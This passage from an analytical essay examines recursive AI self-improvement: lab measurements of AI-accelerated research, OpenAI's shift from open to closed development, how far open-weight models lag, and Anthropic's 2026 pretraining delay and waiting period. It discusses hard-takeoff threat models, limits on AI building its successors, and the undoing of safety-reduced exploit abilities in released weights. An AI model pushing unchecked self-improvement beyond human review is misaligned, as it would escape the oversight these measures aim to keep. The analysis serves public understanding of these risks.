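Another reason for caution is that two of Anthropic's measures use a Claude model as the judge. Language models tend to favour their own output, so the judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble Claude's.

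### From faster work to faster progress

OpenAI cautions that its research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as its figures for code and experiments suggest. For example, suppose coding takes half the time needed to produce a new model, and training runs and decisions take the other half. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the new model still takes 56% as long as before (0.5/8 + 0.5), so the pace of progress less than doubles. Favaro and Clark expect human review to limit progress in the same way once Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

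Their best evidence that progress itself has accelerated is the length of the software tasks that models can do, measured by how long the tasks take people. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes. A year later the best Claude model could manage an hour and a half, and a year after that twelve hours. The length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, so it grows about eightfold in a year instead of threefold. METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure with its existing tasks.

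But laboratories also had more money, computers and staff each year, so we cannot tell from the shorter doubling time how much of the acceleration AI caused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. If he is right, *k*, the ratio of each gain to the one before, may have risen, but neither company has published the figures needed to estimate it.

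### A large industry instead of a small team

Early proponents of seed AI expected a few programmers to write a mind by hand. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted about $100,000 to start on Flare and Aicore, and Goertzel's 2010 budget left at most $700,000 a year for computers. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. At that rate, one researcher would spend Yudkowsky's starting money in a working week and Goertzel's yearly computer budget in about a month. Most of the money goes to training and running models rather than to writing their concepts by hand.

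The method of improvement is also different. Elisson was meant to read, understand and rewrite its own source code. Claude mostly works on the programs, data and experiments that people use to train the next model, rather than editing itself, and it can read the resulting weights little better than its makers can. In Yampolskiy's terms this is still indirect improvement, with people doing a shrinking share of the work.

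Some early expectations have held up. Yudkowsky thought programming would be an AI's natural domain, and AI has taken over most programming work. Goertzel expected AI to need people for longer, and so far he has been right. Yampolskiy's guess that self-improvement would need roughly human ability also looks fairly accurate, because models contributed little to AI research until they could do much of a programmer's job.

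None of this refutes Yudkowsky's prediction of a hard takeoff. He expected rapid improvement to begin once an AI no longer needed its programmers, and no laboratory has reported reaching that point. Both sides would have predicted a slow start with people involved if they had known that the seed would be this expensive.

### OpenAI's change from open to closed

OpenAI tested the old plan for open development with far more money than the plan's supporters on the mailing lists had. In its founding announcement of December 2015, the nonprofit said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs, Altman and Musk, argued that distributing AI widely would protect against its abuse.

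The founders soon discussed in private how long OpenAI would stay open. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an e-mail that criticised their enthusiasm for open source and linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the objection for the other founders. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from the AI, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was still the right strategy, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup."

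OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024, when Musk was suing it for abandoning its mission, so it chose messages that helped its case. The messages are still good evidence that some of the founders planned from the start to open first and close later, the course that Bostrom would soon discuss. The public learned of this gradually. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a language model, fearing it would be misused, and released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It offered the next model, GPT-3, only as a paid service.

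OpenAI's need for money pushed it in the same direction. By 2017 its founders had concluded that they would need far more than a charity could raise. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". A few months later OpenAI set up a company that could take investments, and Microsoft put in the first billion dollars.

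When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told James Vincent of The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that safety would become more important. He said of the earlier openness, "We were wrong." His 2016 message had treated openness as a temporary strategy, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a mistake. He also predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but that has not happened. OpenAI itself released two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, although it kept its strongest ones closed.

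Outsiders cannot tell whether profit or concern about misuse led OpenAI to keep GPT-4's weights private, because either motive alone would have led to the same decision. The case shows that a promise of openness does little to constrain a project once it needs billions of dollars.

The founding of Anthropic also tested Yudkowsky's idea that engineers should be able to leave and take their work with them. A group of OpenAI's staff, including Amodei, left to start the company in 2021. They took their knowledge but not the models, so they had to raise new money and train their own. Their departure created a second large closed laboratory, which now competes with OpenAI. Neither a single organisation, as the Singularity Institute had intended, nor the public holds the AI that helps to build AI.

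### How far behind the downloadable models are

Anyone can download the weights of some very capable models, mostly Chinese ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models, using an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days since that model became available.

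On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both lags were shorter when the weights were released, at 64 days for Kimi and 175 for Ergo, because a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Earlier open flagships also started two to six months behind, including Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 (130 days).

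The size of the lag also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the new Kimi scored 55 on a different index by the same firm, two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports another estimate, by Mozilla. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark reflects what people wanted from AI when it was made. It notes that DeepSeek-R1 caused a sensation in January 2025 although hardly anyone used it for valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its money.

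An open model may also lag further behind in one ability than in others, sometimes because its developer wants it to. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. The reduction may not last, since anyone with the weights can try to train the ability back in.

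These figures all compare publicly available models, but laboratories have their models before the public does. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output, for example, marks the date when staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. If a company uses a model for two months before releasing it, a rival that matches the model three months after the release is five months behind. Moonshot also has a private lead, and a small part of it is visible because the company sold access to K3.1 Pro for eleven days before anyone could download it. The private models matter most for self-improvement because they are the ones that help build the next generation.

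A short lag does not prove that methods spread quickly. Moonshot's researchers might have found the same methods independently, read about them, or trained their model on the output of closed models, which is called distillation. American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports Moonshot's reply that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. He adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after Anthropic and others had tightened their defences against distillation. This later improvement is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company can have original ideas and also learn from a rival's output, possibly output it had collected before then.

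Whatever the reason, these years fit Hanson's view that AI developers would keep catching up with one another better than Yudkowsky's view that gains would stay in one project. But even if followers stay the same number of months behind, the gap in capability can grow. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a developer three months behind has a model that handles tasks about 60% as long as the leader's. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to one month, the model of a developer three months behind would handle tasks only an eighth as long.

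### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

A small lead also limits how long a careful developer can wait. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

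Anthropic will also try a waiting period to slow the loop in which AI helps build AI. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would require every company to wait, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

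The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to achieve less than its 14-day waiting period. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most progress continues during the delay because the rest of Anthropic's research does. The waiting period keeps each new AI, the best researcher available, out of the work. In the group's model, keeping the 14-day wait throughout a takeoff delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

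These forecasts come from a model and have wide ranges. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. The company also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it can keep using its previous model for research while it waits.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) called the offer to slow down extremely inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who proposes slowing to 50. He now put the proposed speed at 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability, so a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. Lifland wants a pause in AI research followed by an agreement with China, because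 he thinks achieving very low risk would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

### What the laboratories do not disclose

Nearly all the figures on AI's share of AI research come from companies that sell AI. Fortune (2026) reported that just before Anthropic offered its shares to the public, it was describing its rapid progress and urging the industry to pause. A company in that position gains from appearing to be ahead, and perhaps also from appearing responsible. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account along with a lot of sincere belief. Anthropic's admissions, such as the failure of the method to transfer to full-sized models, make its account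 more credible. But outsiders cannot tell how many other experiments failed, or which measures the company tried and left out.

OpenAI now argues for a different kind of openness, which means publishing what its systems can do without releasing the systems themselves. In December 2025, it described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI's September 2026 post says the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the laboratories. Each company still chooses what to publish. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, published in October 2026, Perrigo treated an outside report on the companies' self-improvement work as a rare look at the subject.

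Settling the old dispute would require the missing information. To find out whether self-improvement is compounding, researchers would have to know how long each laboratory took to find improvements of a given size, with and without its newest AI. To measure how far closed models lead open ones, they would need the scores and dates of models that nobody outside the laboratories has used. A laboratory's published figures for code would look the same whether it was much closer to full self-improvement than it admits or much further away than it hopes.

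Independent evaluators inside the companies could close some of this gap. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Amodei wants the law to require this of all frontier companies. Such evaluators could check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days. The dispute also calls for comparing the results with what happens when the same laboratory publishes everything, and evaluators could not run that experiment.
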